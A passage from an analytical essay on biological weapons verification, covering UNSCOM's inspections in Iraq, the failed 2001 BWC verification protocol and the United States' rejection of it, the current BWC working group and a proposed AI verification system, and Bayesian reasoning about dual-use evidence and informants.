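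After the war, the staff converted the plant to match its cover story. Smithson writes that President Saddam Hussein approved the conversion in April 1991, with animal feed and a biological pesticide as the cover products. Iraq did make both. By UNMOVIC's figures, the plant's main feed line made 6.5 tonnes from brewery waste in 1994, and the pesticide line made about 50 tonnes a year. Farmers disliked the pesticide because they had to apply it by hand, one plant at a time. In July 1995 an outside laboratory found that samples killed fewer than a quarter of the test insects, and the researcher told inspectors that he had never raised such results with the plant.

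Biopreparat's real medicines had been a better cover than Iraq's poor pesticide. But a badly run state factory under sanctions might also make poor pesticide, and Iraq had an explanation for most of the building's odd features. The inspectors made more progress by studying what Iraq had bought.

### Thirty-nine tonnes of growth medium

Hospitals use small amounts of growth medium, a nutrient mixture for growing microbes, to identify infections. In 1988 an Iraqi import agency bought nearly 39 tonnes of it, which Iraq told UNSCOM was for hospital laboratories. By Iraq's own figures, its hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year in total. At that rate the purchase would have lasted nearly two centuries, but the manufacturer guaranteed the medium for four or five years.

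Iraq called the purchase a one-time mistake. UNSCOM found several reasons to disbelieve this:

- The medium came in drums of 25 to 100 kilograms, while hospitals normally buy packages of a kilogram or less because an open package spoils quickly.
- The agency had bought only a few types, and not the ones that hospitals use most.
- The Ministry of Health had gone on buying its usual small quantities through its own import office. It ordered a few kilograms of two types only months after the agency had bought more than two tonnes of them.
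- Iraq had bought more in 1989 and 1990.

The inspectors found about 22 of the 39 tonnes of medium still in storage. Iraq said that the other 17 tonnes had gone to provincial hospitals, where rioters destroyed all of it, along with the paperwork, after the war. None had gone to regions without riots, such as Baghdad. Nobody had sent the looted hospitals replacements, although tonnes of the same medium remained in good condition. Iraq supported this account with delivery documents but later admitted that officials had "recreated" them.

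This material balance worked because growth medium, unlike a living culture, does not multiply. Foreign companies had also sold the medium to Iraq, so UNSCOM could ask them and their governments what Iraq had received. Proposals to account for the chips used to train AI models rely on the same reasoning.

The missing 17 tonnes of growth medium did not prove that Iraq had made weapons, since a chaotic government could have lost them. They were still strong evidence, because inspectors could check part of every innocent explanation, and the results counted against Iraq. Even so, in April 1995 UNSCOM reported only a "high risk" that Iraq had bought the medium and equipment for biological weapons and used part of them.

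### A partial admission and a defection

Iraq tried to trade an answer about its biological program for relief from sanctions. At the end of May, Deputy Prime Minister Tariq Aziz told Rolf Ekéus, the Swedish diplomat who headed UNSCOM, that Iraq would address the biological question if its prospects of rejoining the international community looked good. Iraqi officials refused even to meet the biologists who had come with Ekéus. On July 1, in a short oral presentation, Iraq admitted that it had run an offensive program and produced agents in quantity at Al Hakam, but it denied putting them into weapons.

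In its *Chronology of Main Events*, UNSCOM credits this admission to its own investigations. The dates support the claim, since no senior insider had yet defected. But Iraq also wanted the embargo lifted, and the accounting probably worked as well as it did because unresolved doubts could prolong the embargo. Russia faced no comparable penalty for leaving doubts unresolved.

A second *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995), dated October 11, describes what followed. On August 4 Iraq submitted what it called its full, final and complete disclosure, which still denied any weapons. UNSCOM's experts had already told Iraq that the draft was deficient. They strongly suspected that officials had adjusted the figures for production and growth medium to explain the missing tonnes. On August 7 Lieutenant General Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law and the longtime head of the weapons programs, left Baghdad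 for Jordan. On August 17 Iraq withdrew the disclosure and admitted that it had filled 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agents just before the war. On August 20 UNSCOM took possession of a large cache of documents from a farm.

Aziz said that Kamel had hidden all this from the country's leaders. This is hard to believe, because the Wilson Center's *Meeting between Saddam Hussein and His Security Council* (1995), a captured Iraqi record from that February, shows Saddam and his advisers discussing the biological file and how Ekéus might interpret it.

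Iraq made its new admissions five days before Ekéus met Kamel in Amman, so officials were probably reacting to what they feared he would say. Only about 200 of the many captured papers concerned biological weapons, and most of those dealt with research and added little. The inspectors' accounting had already forced Iraq to admit that it had produced biological agents, and Kamel's defection led it to admit that it had put them in weapons.

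In December 1995 UNSCOM ordered all work at Al Hakam to stop and sealed the production buildings, and in 1996 it supervised the plant's destruction. The visits to Russia never led to anything comparable. Smithson argues that the inspections and the loss of Al Hakam effectively ended the Iraqi program. Yet in 1999 UNSCOM conceded that Iraq had "very substantially misled" it for its first four years, while its inspectors were in the country with these powers. During that time it reported some positive conclusions to the Security Council that it later had to revise.

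### Missiles that inspectors could count

Iraq secretly destroyed its biological weapons in 1991, without the supervision the Security Council required. This also destroyed the best evidence that they were gone. Iraq said it had blown up 157 filled bombs, but by 1998 inspectors had found the remains of at most 60. It also said it had ordered all documents on the program destroyed, then produced some whenever UNSCOM pressed hard enough. UNSCOM held hundreds of interviews, and the answers often contradicted Iraq's written account. Smithson reports that scientists had signed a paper in 1991 accepting execution if they revealed how far the program had gone, which made the right to interview them less useful.

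UNSCOM's missile inspectors had the same rights in Iraq as its biological inspectors and faced the same obstruction, but they did far better. Iraq had imported 819 long-range missiles from a single supplier, which gave UNSCOM delivery figures and serial numbers. Inspectors dug up and identified the engines of missiles that Iraq said it had destroyed. In November 1997 UNSCOM's members said they were satisfied that it had accounted for 817 of the 819, although it could not trace seven missiles that Iraq had built itself. The biological team could not produce any such accounting because it did not trust Iraq's figures for what it had made or destroyed.

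The comparison between missiles and biological weapons in Iraq is the best evidence that verification depends on the technology as well as on inspectors' rights. The test is imperfect because Iraq lied more thoroughly about biology and denied until 1995 that it had a biological weapons program. But even if Iraq had behaved better, a batch of microbes would not have had a serial number or left an engine in the ground, as a missile does.

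Iraq submitted two more "final" disclosures, in 1996 and 1997, and international experts rejected both. In July 1998 another panel, which met in Baghdad at Iraq's request, could not verify the figures for weapons, agents or growth medium. The next month Iraq demanded that UNSCOM either show that Iraq still had forbidden items or declare it disarmed. UNSCOM refused, arguing that this would reverse the burden of proof even though Iraq controlled the most important information. UNSCOM reported in January 1999 that it had no confidence that Iraq had destroyed all its agents, that no biological weapons remained or that Iraq had lost the capability to make them.

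### Curveball and the search after 2003

UNSCOM's inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes. Enemark (2000) wrote in *Protection Pending* that the UN still suspected Iraq of keeping a biological program. In October 2002 the CIA stated in *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* that Iraq had "invested more heavily in biological weapons" since the inspections ended. When inspectors returned that November, now under UNMOVIC, they began with UNSCOM's 1999 list of unresolved questions. The list recorded what inspectors could not account for, but readers could easily take it for a list of what Iraq was hiding.

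An informant code-named Curveball, an Iraqi engineer who had sought asylum in Germany in 1999, seemed to fill the gap. He told German intelligence officers that he had worked on truck-mounted laboratories that could make biological agents and move before inspectors arrived. The Germans passed his reports to the Americans but gave them almost no chance to question him. On February 5, 2003, the American secretary of state, Colin Powell, described the mobile laboratories to the Security Council as fact. The laboratories did not exist, and in 2011 Curveball admitted that he had invented them.

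His story was persuasive partly because it explained why inspectors had found nothing. If the laboratories were mobile, an empty building was no evidence that they didn't exist. Vladimir Pasechnik, by contrast, had described fixed institutes that visitors could check.

After the American-led invasion in March 2003, the Iraq Survey Group searched the country with advantages that inspectors could not have had, including captured archives and scientists in custody. It found no active biological weapons program and no mobile laboratories. Iraq Survey Group (2004) reported that Iraq had developed its own growth medium in the 1990s, which would have made any later count based on imports less reliable. The group found no direct evidence that Iraq had used this medium to grow anthrax after 1991. Several sources told the group that the pesticide work at Al Hakam had been a cover for keeping the plant's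 equipment and capability. The group suspected that Iraq meant to restart the weapons program some day.

UNSCOM had therefore been right about Al Hakam's past and right that Iraq was still lying, but Iraq apparently had no biological weapons left to declare. Kamel had told Ekéus in Amman on August 22, 1995, that Iraq destroyed its biological weapons after the inspections began. UNSCOM could use his defection to expose what Iraq had done, but it had no way to confirm that the weapons were gone.

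## Why no verification protocol was agreed

While UNSCOM was searching Iraq, the members of the BWC were trying to write inspection rules for themselves. They could not copy much from the Iraq inspections, which the Security Council had imposed on a defeated country and backed with an embargo. The United States, Russia, China and Iran would each have to accept the new rules for their own laboratories. By 2001 the members had a nearly finished draft of a verification protocol, a legally binding addition to the treaty. The United States rejected it that July, and the members have never agreed on a protocol.

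### The expert study of 1992 and 1993

In September 1991 a review conference asked government experts to determine what verification was technically possible before diplomats debated what was acceptable. The group, known as VEREX, met four times in Geneva between March 1992 and September 1993. Tibor Tóth, a Hungarian ambassador who later chaired the negotiations, led it. The conference wanted measures that could show whether a member held agents of types and in quantities that had no peaceful justification, so the experts had to test every proposed measure against the purpose criterion.

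The Ad Hoc Group of Governmental Experts' *Report* (1993) covers 21 verification measures. Some could be done from a distance, such as reading published research, tracking exports or photographing sites from satellites. Others would require inspectors to enter sites to interview staff, audit records, take samples or install monitoring instruments. The experts assessed each measure's strengths and weaknesses, its cost, its effect on legitimate research and business secrets, and how well it could distinguish forbidden work from permitted work.

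The experts agreed that no single measure could reliably show whether a state was breaking the ban. They were somewhat more hopeful about combining measures, and worked through five examples, one of which used declarations, information sharing, satellite imagery and visual inspection. Some combinations were more useful than the same measures used separately, for instance because the results of one measure helped inspectors decide where to apply another. But some weaknesses remained in every combination, and a few combinations made them worse. Many of the measures also depended on agreed lists of agents, which the experts expected to be hard to draw up.

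They concluded that some of the measures would strengthen the treaty by making members' activities more transparent. This was a much weaker claim than saying that the measures would expose a violator. Eight years later, the Americans judged the draft protocol mainly by whether it would expose violators, while most other governments judged it mainly by whether it would increase transparency.

The Netherlands and Canada also ran a joint trial inspection of a large vaccine plant, and Britain ran one at a pharmaceutical pilot plant. All three governments told the other experts that the inspections had not exposed commercial secrets. This was encouraging but limited evidence, since the hosts were cooperative. The experts' summary does not record any test of whether inspectors could have recognized a disguised weapons plant.

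Americans who opposed the protocol drew a different lesson from test inspections. *Arms Control without Arms Control* (Roberts 2003), a paper for a U.S. Air Force research institute, cited such tests in support of the American position. Both readings may be right, because an inspection can protect a company's secrets by showing the inspectors too little to judge what the company is doing.

### Six years of negotiation

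A special conference in 1994 set up the Ad Hoc Group, a negotiating body open to all members, which began work in January 1995. Many negotiators had just finished the Chemical Weapons Convention and hoped to use its inspection system as a model. Some thought they could finish before the end of 1996, according to *Reflections of a negotiator on the BTWC Ad Hoc Group*, The Trench's introduction to a history by Robert Mathews, a scientific adviser to the Australian delegation.

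The group's task was hard because its instructions set conflicting aims. The measures should cover all relevant facilities and activities, and be reliable, cost-effective and "as non-intrusive as possible" (quoted in Dando and Whitby 2025). Inspecting every relevant facility is expensive, and inspectors who intrude as little as possible will seldom learn what a building is for.

By early 2001 the negotiators had a text of 343 pages, with the disputed wording in square brackets. Several delegations, including South Africa and the European Union, asked Tóth for a complete proposal. On March 30 he issued a shorter draft that replaced the bracketed wording with compromises. *Hurdles Cleared, Obstacles Remaining* (Rissanen 2001) reports that the next session ended in May with applause. The group planned to settle the matter in the summer.

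### How the draft would have worked

In *The Composite Protocol Text* (2001), Pearson, Dando and Sims went through Tóth's draft article by article. They were British academics who strongly supported the draft, so their description of it is more useful than their evaluation. The draft would have created an international organization with a director-general, a technical staff and an Executive Council of member states to make the main decisions.

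The draft kept the purpose criterion by copying Article I's definition of a biological weapon. It also listed agents and equipment, mainly to determine who had to report. The lists were meant to give inspectors somewhere to start without limiting the treaty's ban, which could still cover an unlisted microbe and allow legitimate use of a listed one.

Each member would have declared its biological defense programs every year, as well as its highest-security laboratories, certain work with listed agents, and certain factories that made vaccines or other microbial products. Members would have declared laboratories at the second-highest security level only if they were larger than 100 square meters and did particular kinds of work. A member that was a year late with its first declaration would have lost access to other members' declarations.

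Members would also have had to declare past offensive programs, but only those between 1946 and the date the BWC took effect for them, which for Russia was 1975. This left out most of Biopreparat's history, which Russia could not have reported without admitting a breach of the treaty. The draft would not have required the full account of its past that David Kelly wanted from Russia.

The protocol's staff could have made at most 120 visits a year worldwide. Between 60 and 90 would have gone to declared sites chosen at random, to check that the declarations matched the activities and to teach the staff what normal facilities looked like. No country would have received more than seven random visits a year, and no site more than three in five years. UNSCOM's biological team had made more than 120 visits in six months in Iraq alone.

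If a declaration looked wrong or incomplete, the staff would first have asked the government to explain it. If that did not settle the question, the government could have invited a visit. If it did not invite one, the director-general would have reported to the Executive Council, which could have ordered a visit. A suspected site that a country had failed to declare would have been harder to reach, because the director-general could only have asked the government to declare it. Another member could also have raised the matter, but the accused government would have chosen which of two procedures applied.

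**Investigations.** A member that suspected a breach could have asked for an investigation of a place where an outbreak or attack had occurred, or of a particular facility. The voting rule depended on the accusation:

| Subject of the request | Location | When the investigation goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged use of biological weapons | The requesting state's territory | Unless three quarters of the council vote against it |
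| Alleged use of biological weapons | Another state's territory | Unless a majority votes against it |
| Suspicious outbreak of disease | The requesting state's territory | Unless two thirds vote against it |
| Suspicious outbreak of disease | Another state's territory | Only if a majority votes for it |
| Suspicious facility | Any member's territory | Only if a majority votes for it |

These majorities counted only members who were present and voting. The rules made it easier for a country to invite investigators in than to send them to a rival. The Chemical Weapons Convention is stricter because a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of its council vote to stop it.

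Even so, the draft protocol would have been a great improvement on complaining to the Security Council. No government would have had a veto, so the Soviet Union could not have blocked an inquiry into the Sverdlovsk outbreak on its own. But the United States would have needed a majority of the protocol's executive council, and the draft did not accept press reports alone as evidence. American officials would probably have had to show other governments some of their satellite photographs and informants' reports, and many of those governments would not have wanted to offend Moscow.

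The draft protocol would have let hosts protect their secrets through managed access. During a random visit, the host would have decided how much the visitors saw inside the site. In an investigation, the two sides would have negotiated access and the host would have made the final decision, though it would have had to make every reasonable effort to show that it was complying. Officials at Obolensk had kept the British and Americans out of the plague laboratories in 1991 by citing quarantine rules, and a host could have given the same excuse under the draft. A refusal would have given other governments some evidence of a violation, but some innocent companies would also have refused.

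### The American case against the draft

The Ad Hoc Group met again on July 23, 2001, and delegations speaking for more than 50 of the roughly 55 participating countries supported the draft protocol as the basis for a final agreement. On July 25 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told them that the United States would not accept the draft, even with changes. *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (Mahley, 2001) contains his full speech.

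Mahley began with the model for the protocol, which was chemical weapons verification. Making chemical weapons requires certain ingredients that, for economic reasons, come from a limited number of plants with special equipment for handling toxic and corrosive materials. Governments can list all these plants, and inspectors can visit them regularly. An unlisted plant of this kind is suspicious in itself. In biology, almost any facility of some size could switch to weapons work. Mahley said that the United States alone had thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, of relevant sites, and that they changed too often for any list to stay accurate.

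The draft therefore covered only some of the relevant sites, and inspectors would visit a random sample of those. Mahley called this "twice-removed randomness". Most visits would go to countries unlikely to have a weapons program, because most of the world's biological work takes place there. Attempts to spread the visits more evenly had not solved this. A government with a weapons program could put it in a building it did not have to declare.

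He did not think stronger inspections would help. His government had considered the most intrusive inspections physically possible and concluded that even these would not give useful, accurate or complete information. Adding more would only increase the danger to legitimate work.

Mahley saw that danger for both the US biological defense program and companies. The program was the largest of any country in the talks, so the United States had the most military information to lose. If the draft had required detailed reports from every defense laboratory, the reports would have shown an enemy what the country could protect itself against. Exempting some laboratories would have shown a violator where to hide. A plant's capacity reveals the size of the company's market, and the layout of its equipment can explain why it is efficient. A company that covered up such things during a visit might look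 guilty, and a rival or a hostile government could then accuse it of making weapons.

The history of the 1990s supports much of this. British and American teams entered Russian institutes with detailed information from defectors and still could not establish whether the program had ended. Random visits under the draft protocol would have begun without such information and given the host more control. Iraq misled UNSCOM for four years even though the inspectors could go anywhere without notice.

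Mahley's argument against the draft he had been given was sound, but Iraq also shows that he went too far when he dismissed even the most intrusive inspections. UNSCOM disproved Iraq's account of Al Hakam by comparing purchases of growth medium with what hospitals used, and this helped to force an admission. But UNSCOM was working in only one country, it could ask foreign suppliers for their records, and Iraq wanted the embargo lifted.

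### Deterrence and habit

Most supporters of the draft did not claim that it would catch every violator. According to The CBW Conventions Bulletin (2001), a journal on chemical and biological arms control, the aim was to combine declarations, visits and investigations so that a government considering cheating could not be sure of hiding it. Pearson and his coauthors expected regular reporting and visits to build confidence over time as members got used to them.

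Pearson, Dando and Sims (2001), in *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol*, called the American decision a huge mistake. They saw the protocol as one part of a "web of deterrence" that also included export controls, defenses such as vaccines, and the threat of punishment. None of these alone would stop a determined government, but together they might persuade it that a weapons program was not worth the risk. On this view, it was unfair to reject inspections for being insufficient on their own.

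Soviet records contain some evidence of deterrence. The prospect of foreign inspectors under a chemical weapons treaty led the Politburo, which was already cheating, to discuss destroying its biological stocks. But the Politburo planned to keep the research and the factories, which were easier to explain. This suggests that inspections might push a violator toward a smaller or better-hidden program without making it stop.

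Pearson and his colleagues also questioned whether the American objections were as old as Mahley said. They counted more than 450 working papers in the negotiations, of which the United States had submitted about 16, compared with 44 from Britain and 78 from South Africa. The count is weak evidence, because a delegation can object without writing a paper. Stronger evidence against Mahley's account is a 1998 paper in which the United States and 28 other countries endorsed a protocol with declarations, visits and investigations. Rosenberg, in *Allergic Reaction*, noted that both American parties had supported strengthening the ban since Nixon's time. President Clinton had called in 1996 for on-site investigations of suspicious outbreaks and suspected attacks. By 2001 George W. Bush was president, and Mahley said that officials at the most senior levels had considered the draft.

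Some Americans outside government took a middle position. Steinbruner, Gallagher and Gunther, in *A Tough Call*, thought the draft would improve compliance among countries that already wanted to comply. This would still have been useful, because a government may not know everything its laboratories and companies are doing, and mandatory annual reporting would force it to find out. James Leonard, a former American ambassador to the Conference on Disarmament, told a House subcommittee in July 2001 that the draft was clearly imperfect but would make the United States safer.

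The two sides disagreed partly because they applied different standards of verification. The Trench's *Aiming for a future verification system for the BTWC*, a 2024 essay, distinguishes three. Adequate verification tolerates some uncertainty where a violation would probably not be a serious threat, effective verification gives enough warning for other countries to act, and certain verification gives complete assurance. Most supporters of the draft defended it as adequate, while Mahley wanted something closer to effective verification. He had good reasons, since even a small secret program might be dangerous. But the members had never agreed on which standard to apply, so they could not agree on whether the draft met it.

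### Drug companies and secret defense projects

American drug companies had worried about inspections since Russian visitors came to two Pfizer sites in 1994, and the industry lobbied against routine visits. Its concerns appear throughout Mahley's speech, but how much they affected the outcome is less clear. Mahley's main objection was that the draft would not work, and he would have had to make that case even if no company had complained. Several European countries with large drug industries supported the draft.

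Industry may have influenced the draft's contents more than its rejection. Some factories that made microbial products for sale would have had to give only general information and would have been exempt from random visits at least until the protocol's first review conference. The host's right to decide what visitors saw would also have protected companies. These concessions made the draft easier for companies to accept, but they also strengthened Mahley's argument that visits would find nothing.

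On September 4, 2001, six weeks after the rejection, the *New York Times* reported on secret American biological defense projects, showing that the government had secrets of its own to protect. According to Brugger's *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted*, these included a facility for producing biological agents, a model of a biological bomb and plans for a new strain of anthrax. Some people asked whether the projects broke the BWC, which allows defensive work but not weapons.

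The projects may well have been defensive. A government can build a model of an enemy's weapon to learn about it, or set up a small plant to find out how easily one could go unnoticed. But if British and American visitors had found the same things in a Russian institute in 1994, they would have taken them as strong evidence of a weapons program. Inspectors in the United States would have needed to know the purpose of the projects, and the officials in charge would have had to explain it without revealing the results.

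The timing made some critics of the United States suspicious, but it does not show that the government rejected the protocol to hide these projects. Mahley had said openly in July that biological defense was one of his main concerns. Still, the report made his argument look different, because the secrecy he had defended as protecting Americans from an enemy would also have kept other governments from checking whether the United States was complying. Foreign governments reacted very little to the news, perhaps because few wanted to pursue a charge they could not investigate.

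### Export controls and definitions

The talks covered more than verification. Zelicoff pointed out in *An Impractical Protocol* that the BWC covers disarmament, scientific cooperation and limits on the transfer of dangerous materials, and the talks followed the same division. Article X promises members the fullest possible exchange of equipment and knowledge for peaceful purposes, which many developing countries took as a promise of access to technology. Meanwhile, Western countries coordinated their export controls through an informal body, the Australia Group, and refused some sales that might help a weapons program.

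Iran and other developing countries wanted the protocol to restrict export controls. In the week of the American rejection, one delegation demanded that members dissolve any separate export control system once the protocol took effect. Mahley said that the United States would never give up its controls in exchange for inspections. He added that the countries pressing hardest for something in return were the ones most likely to face a biological threat, so he could not see why they needed an incentive to accept better security.

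Tóth tried to satisfy both sides in his draft. It left each government to take the measures it thought necessary to keep its exports peaceful. Members would also have reported yearly totals for exports of four kinds of dual-use goods, and a later conference would have reviewed the arrangement. This gave Iran much less than it wanted.

Russia instead wanted the protocol to include definitions and thresholds. According to The CBW Conventions Bulletin, a compromise would require Russia to give way on these, China on what members had to declare, and Western countries on scientific cooperation. If the protocol had said how much of an agent counted as a weapon, a state could have kept a little less and claimed to be within the law. Mahley found proposals to fix such definitions disturbing. To address this problem, Tóth's draft said that its definitions applied only to the protocol's own procedures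 and left Article I unchanged.

Because of these disputes, the draft might have failed even if the United States had accepted it. More than 50 countries had called it a good basis for a final agreement, but that did not commit them to every compromise in it. Iran, Russia or China could still have refused at the end. American support would probably have put them under heavy pressure to agree, since a refusal would then have made them responsible for the failure. Because the United States rejected the draft first, no other government with objections had to explain them.

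The talks stopped in August 2001. At a review conference later that year, the United States tried to end the Ad Hoc Group's mandate. In a statement to the conference, published by the Acronym Institute, a disarmament organization, the United States argued that the protocol would never have hampered countries that joined the BWC and ignored it. The attempt failed and the mandate remains formally open, so some governments may insist on reviving it instead of starting afresh.

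### Russia's complaint of 2022

From 2003 the members held yearly meetings on topics such as national laws and responses to disease, but did not negotiate on verification. In 2022 Russia pursued its accusation about American-funded laboratories in Ukraine through the treaty's existing procedures. It first used Article V, and a consultative meeting in Geneva that summer ended without an agreed conclusion. In October Russia complained to the Security Council under Article VI.

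Russia proposed that the Council's 15 members form a commission to investigate. On November 2, 2022, only Russia and China voted for the proposal. Britain, France and the United States voted against it, and the other ten members abstained. It needed nine votes, so it would have failed even without the Western vetoes.

The vote mainly reflected how governments saw Russia's evidence, because nobody outside the dispute had inspected the laboratories for the Council. An organization like the one in Tóth's draft could have sent a technical team to Ukraine if a majority of its own council agreed, and the team's report might have discredited the charge more thoroughly than the vote did. But the case also supports Mahley's warning that countries with political aims would make unfounded allegations and that refuting them would be costly. A government that expects to gain from an accusation may keep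 repeating it whatever inspectors find.

### The present working group

A month after the vote, a review conference agreed to create the current working group. Its recommendations need the consent of every member. The group was supposed to finish in December 2025 but could not agree on a report. Russia also blocked the agenda of the members' annual meeting that month, and the meeting ended after one day.

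Very few negotiators are now arguing about inspections. The draft report would create another working group to develop measures on compliance and verification, possibly including legally binding ones. It would also set up a body to advise members on new science and a system to help countries cooperate. Even if members agreed to all of this, they would only have a new place to negotiate about verification, more than twenty years after the earlier negotiations stopped.

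CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a series of daily reports by an independent observer, describes how the members worked through this text from August 17 to 21, 2026. They marked agreed wording in green and wording accepted only in informal talks in yellow. On the first day, several delegations refused to confirm wording they had already accepted, and the frustrated chairman, Frederico Duque Estrada Meyer of Brazil, ended the meeting early. Smaller groups then made progress.

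By the end of the week, members had agreed on 93.5 percent of the text, counting both colors. This included almost all of the description of what verification talks could cover, because a Dutch diplomat had borrowed wording from Article I. The figure overstates how close they were to agreement, since all of the green wording is provisional until members accept the whole report, and the remaining passages included the hardest ones. Members still disagreed about trade restrictions, as they had in 2001, and about whether the new bodies would have to decide unanimously, which would let any one country block any action.

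Iran and Russia raised most of the objections in recent sessions. Shortly before the August meeting, they had agreed to cooperate more closely on the treaty. The American delegation also questioned the words "legally-binding" in the passage on verification, and India wanted any system to treat all members equally.

CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) quotes a warning from Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who had presided over the 2022 conference. If members did not agree in December, he said, the process risked "imploding", and they would be back where they were before it began. Some delegates were already wondering whether to work through the Geneva Protocol of 1925 instead, since it bans the use of biological weapons and contains no promise of technology for members to dispute.

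The last session opened on December 7, 2026, and was due to end on December 11. In a video message, UN Secretary-General António Guterres reminded delegates that the treaty still provided no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). The members' annual meeting was to follow on December 14 and choose dates for the 2027 review conference, which can accept or reject whatever the working group sends it. Meyer wanted that conference to be able to put decisions into effect at once. If it only starts another process, members may have to wait until the next review conference, due in 2032, to act on the results.

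### An AI verification system

On September 23, 2025, President Trump surprised other members of the Biological Weapons Convention by telling the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead other countries in enforcing the treaty, with the help of "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". After 24 years of American reluctance, this sounded like a change of policy. Russia called the idea "brilliant" (Fluegel, 2025, *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*).

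The speech did not explain how the system would work, and the government published no plan. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026) reports that in December 2025 the United States submitted no paper on the idea to the working group and instead held a lunchtime event in Geneva. There, Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's under secretary for arms control, suggested that AI could help governments fill in their yearly declarations, watch supply chains, flag worrying research and screen orders for synthetic DNA. He mentioned verification only in his last paragraph, without connecting it to AI, and the speakers avoided questions about how anyone could test such a system.

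The Trench, written by someone who had attended the treaty's meetings for 29 years, concluded that the speech had no concrete plan behind it. Fluegel largely agreed about the technical side. He found both skepticism and enthusiasm among specialists, but nobody who thought AI alone could fill the gap in the treaty. He still thought other members should use the president's interest to win American support for smaller improvements, and warned that this interest would fade without a response.

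AI could help check the yearly declarations, which arrive in different languages and levels of detail. The treaty's small office is not authorized to check them. A model could compare them with scientific papers, company records and equipment purchases, and flag discrepancies for a person to examine. UNSCOM found one of its best leads in Iraq by comparing the country's declarations with its purchases of growth medium. But violations are rare, so most discrepancies would have innocent explanations, and someone would have to ask governments about them.

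*How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?*, in Georgetown Security Studies Review, points out that AI cannot create a verification regime that the convention's members have not agreed to. An AI model also needs information to compare, and Russia's declarations have never mentioned its military institutes. Better analysis of public documents might show that this omission is suspicious, but other governments already think so, and inspectors would still need to enter the institutes.

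A model that "everyone can trust" would also be hard to build. If the United States built it, Russia and Iran would have reason to ask what it had been trained to detect and whether it examined American laboratories as closely as theirs. They would need some way to inspect the model before they accepted its findings. CBW Events' daily reports from August 2026 recorded the American questions about a legally binding system but no American proposal for one that used AI.

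## Why dual-use evidence says little about purpose

Most of what inspectors saw in Russia and Iraq had an innocent explanation as well as a guilty one. Large fermenters, locked laboratories and missing paperwork also turn up in legitimate plants, and the more common they are there, the less they prove. The calculation below illustrates this with invented figures that describe no real country.

### A thousand plants

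Suppose a country has 1,000 plants that could make biological agents, and 10 of them secretly work on weapons. Suppose also that a suspicious feature, such as far more capacity than the plant's sales require, appears in 80 percent of the weapons plants and 40 percent of the innocent ones. Inspectors who checked every plant would find the feature in 8 weapons plants and 396 innocent ones. A plant with the feature would have only about a 2 percent chance of being a weapons plant, compared with 1 percent for a plant chosen at random. The other two weapons plants would not have the feature.

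The inspectors in this example make no mistakes, so better instruments would not help them. They get hundreds of false alarms because innocent plants vastly outnumber illicit ones and often have the same feature. If a treaty required an investigation after every alarm, only about one in 50 of the plants its staff investigated would be illicit.

Governments rarely choose plants at random, though. Suppose earlier intelligence gives one plant a 5 percent chance of being illicit, or odds of 1 to 19. Using Bayes' rule, an analyst updates those odds by multiplying them by the ratio of how often the new evidence appears at illicit plants to how often it appears at innocent ones. For spare capacity the ratio is 80 to 40, or 2, so the odds become 2 to 19 and the chance rises only to about 9.5 percent.

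Suppose someone who worked at the plant says it makes weapons. Suppose also that this account is independent of the earlier evidence and is 50 times more likely if the plant is illicit than if it is not. The odds that the plant is illicit then rise to 100 to 19, a probability of about 84 percent.

Leitenberg attributes the exposure of the Soviet program essentially to one well-placed defector in 1989, and much of the British and American concern that followed to two more defectors, in 1992 and 1993.

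Several ambiguous features together are weaker evidence than they seem. Four features that were each twice as common in illicit plants as in legitimate ones would raise the chance that a plant was illicit from 5 percent to about 46 percent, but only if the features were independent. Soviet planners prepared the whole economy for war, so factories often had spare capacity, guards, secrecy and military managers all at once. An analyst who had already noticed the guards would therefore learn little from the secrecy.

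A feature that innocent plants almost never have is much stronger evidence of an illicit purpose than dual-use equipment, even if many illicit plants lack it too. The reinforced halls at some Russian sites were one example. Leitenberg quotes a 1994 newspaper report that the British and American visits had found a "substantial infrastructure with no commercial purpose", but such finds were rare.

### When informants may lie

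The ratio of 50 holds only if people seldom invent such stories. Suppose honest witnesses would report 50 of every 100 illicit plants and, through misunderstanding, 1 of every 100 innocent ones. Suppose also that for one plant in ten, whatever its real purpose, somebody would make up the same story for money, asylum or revenge. Governments would then hear accusations against 55 of every 100 illicit plants and about 11 of every 100 innocent ones. The ratio falls from 50 to about 5, and the plant in the example is about 35 percent likely to be illicit, not 84.

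Governments can regain much of their lost confidence in an informant's account by checking it. Suppose the informant describes a hidden room, and visitors find it where the informant said it was. If true accounts pass such a test nine times in ten and invented ones once in ten, the chance that the account is true rises back to about 72 percent. The detail has to be one that a liar could not have guessed or read about. Curveball's invented mobile laboratories were hard to test in this way.

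An inspection is therefore worth more when an insider has told the inspectors what to look for. Proposals for checking AI agreements also rely on insiders. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists six ways to check how states use large numbers of AI chips, and three of them depend on people: whistleblowing, staff interviews and intelligence work. Whistleblowing and interviews need little new technology, but Baker and colleagues cannot say how well they would work, since that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. Very few people at Biopreparat's institutes officially knew about the weapons work.

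### Inspections that reveal too much

If ambiguous evidence were the only difficulty, a state could prove its innocence by opening everything to inspectors. States seldom do this, and Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that they refuse because inspections open enough to reveal cheating may also show an enemy how to attack. Rivals therefore continue expensive arms races even though they could often reach the same balance of power more cheaply by agreement. Fear that the other side will cheat, the usual explanation, is not enough on its own because inspections could remove that fear.

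In the bargaining model, one state may arm in secret. The other offers it concessions in return for restraint, and can attack or build up its own forces if it discovers cheating. In each period, secret arming succeeds with probability λ. If it has not yet succeeded, monitoring detects it with probability τ. The cheater loses its concessions with probability λ + τ(1 − λ). A deal can hold only if the expected loss of concessions is at least as large as the expected gain from the new weapons, minus their cost.

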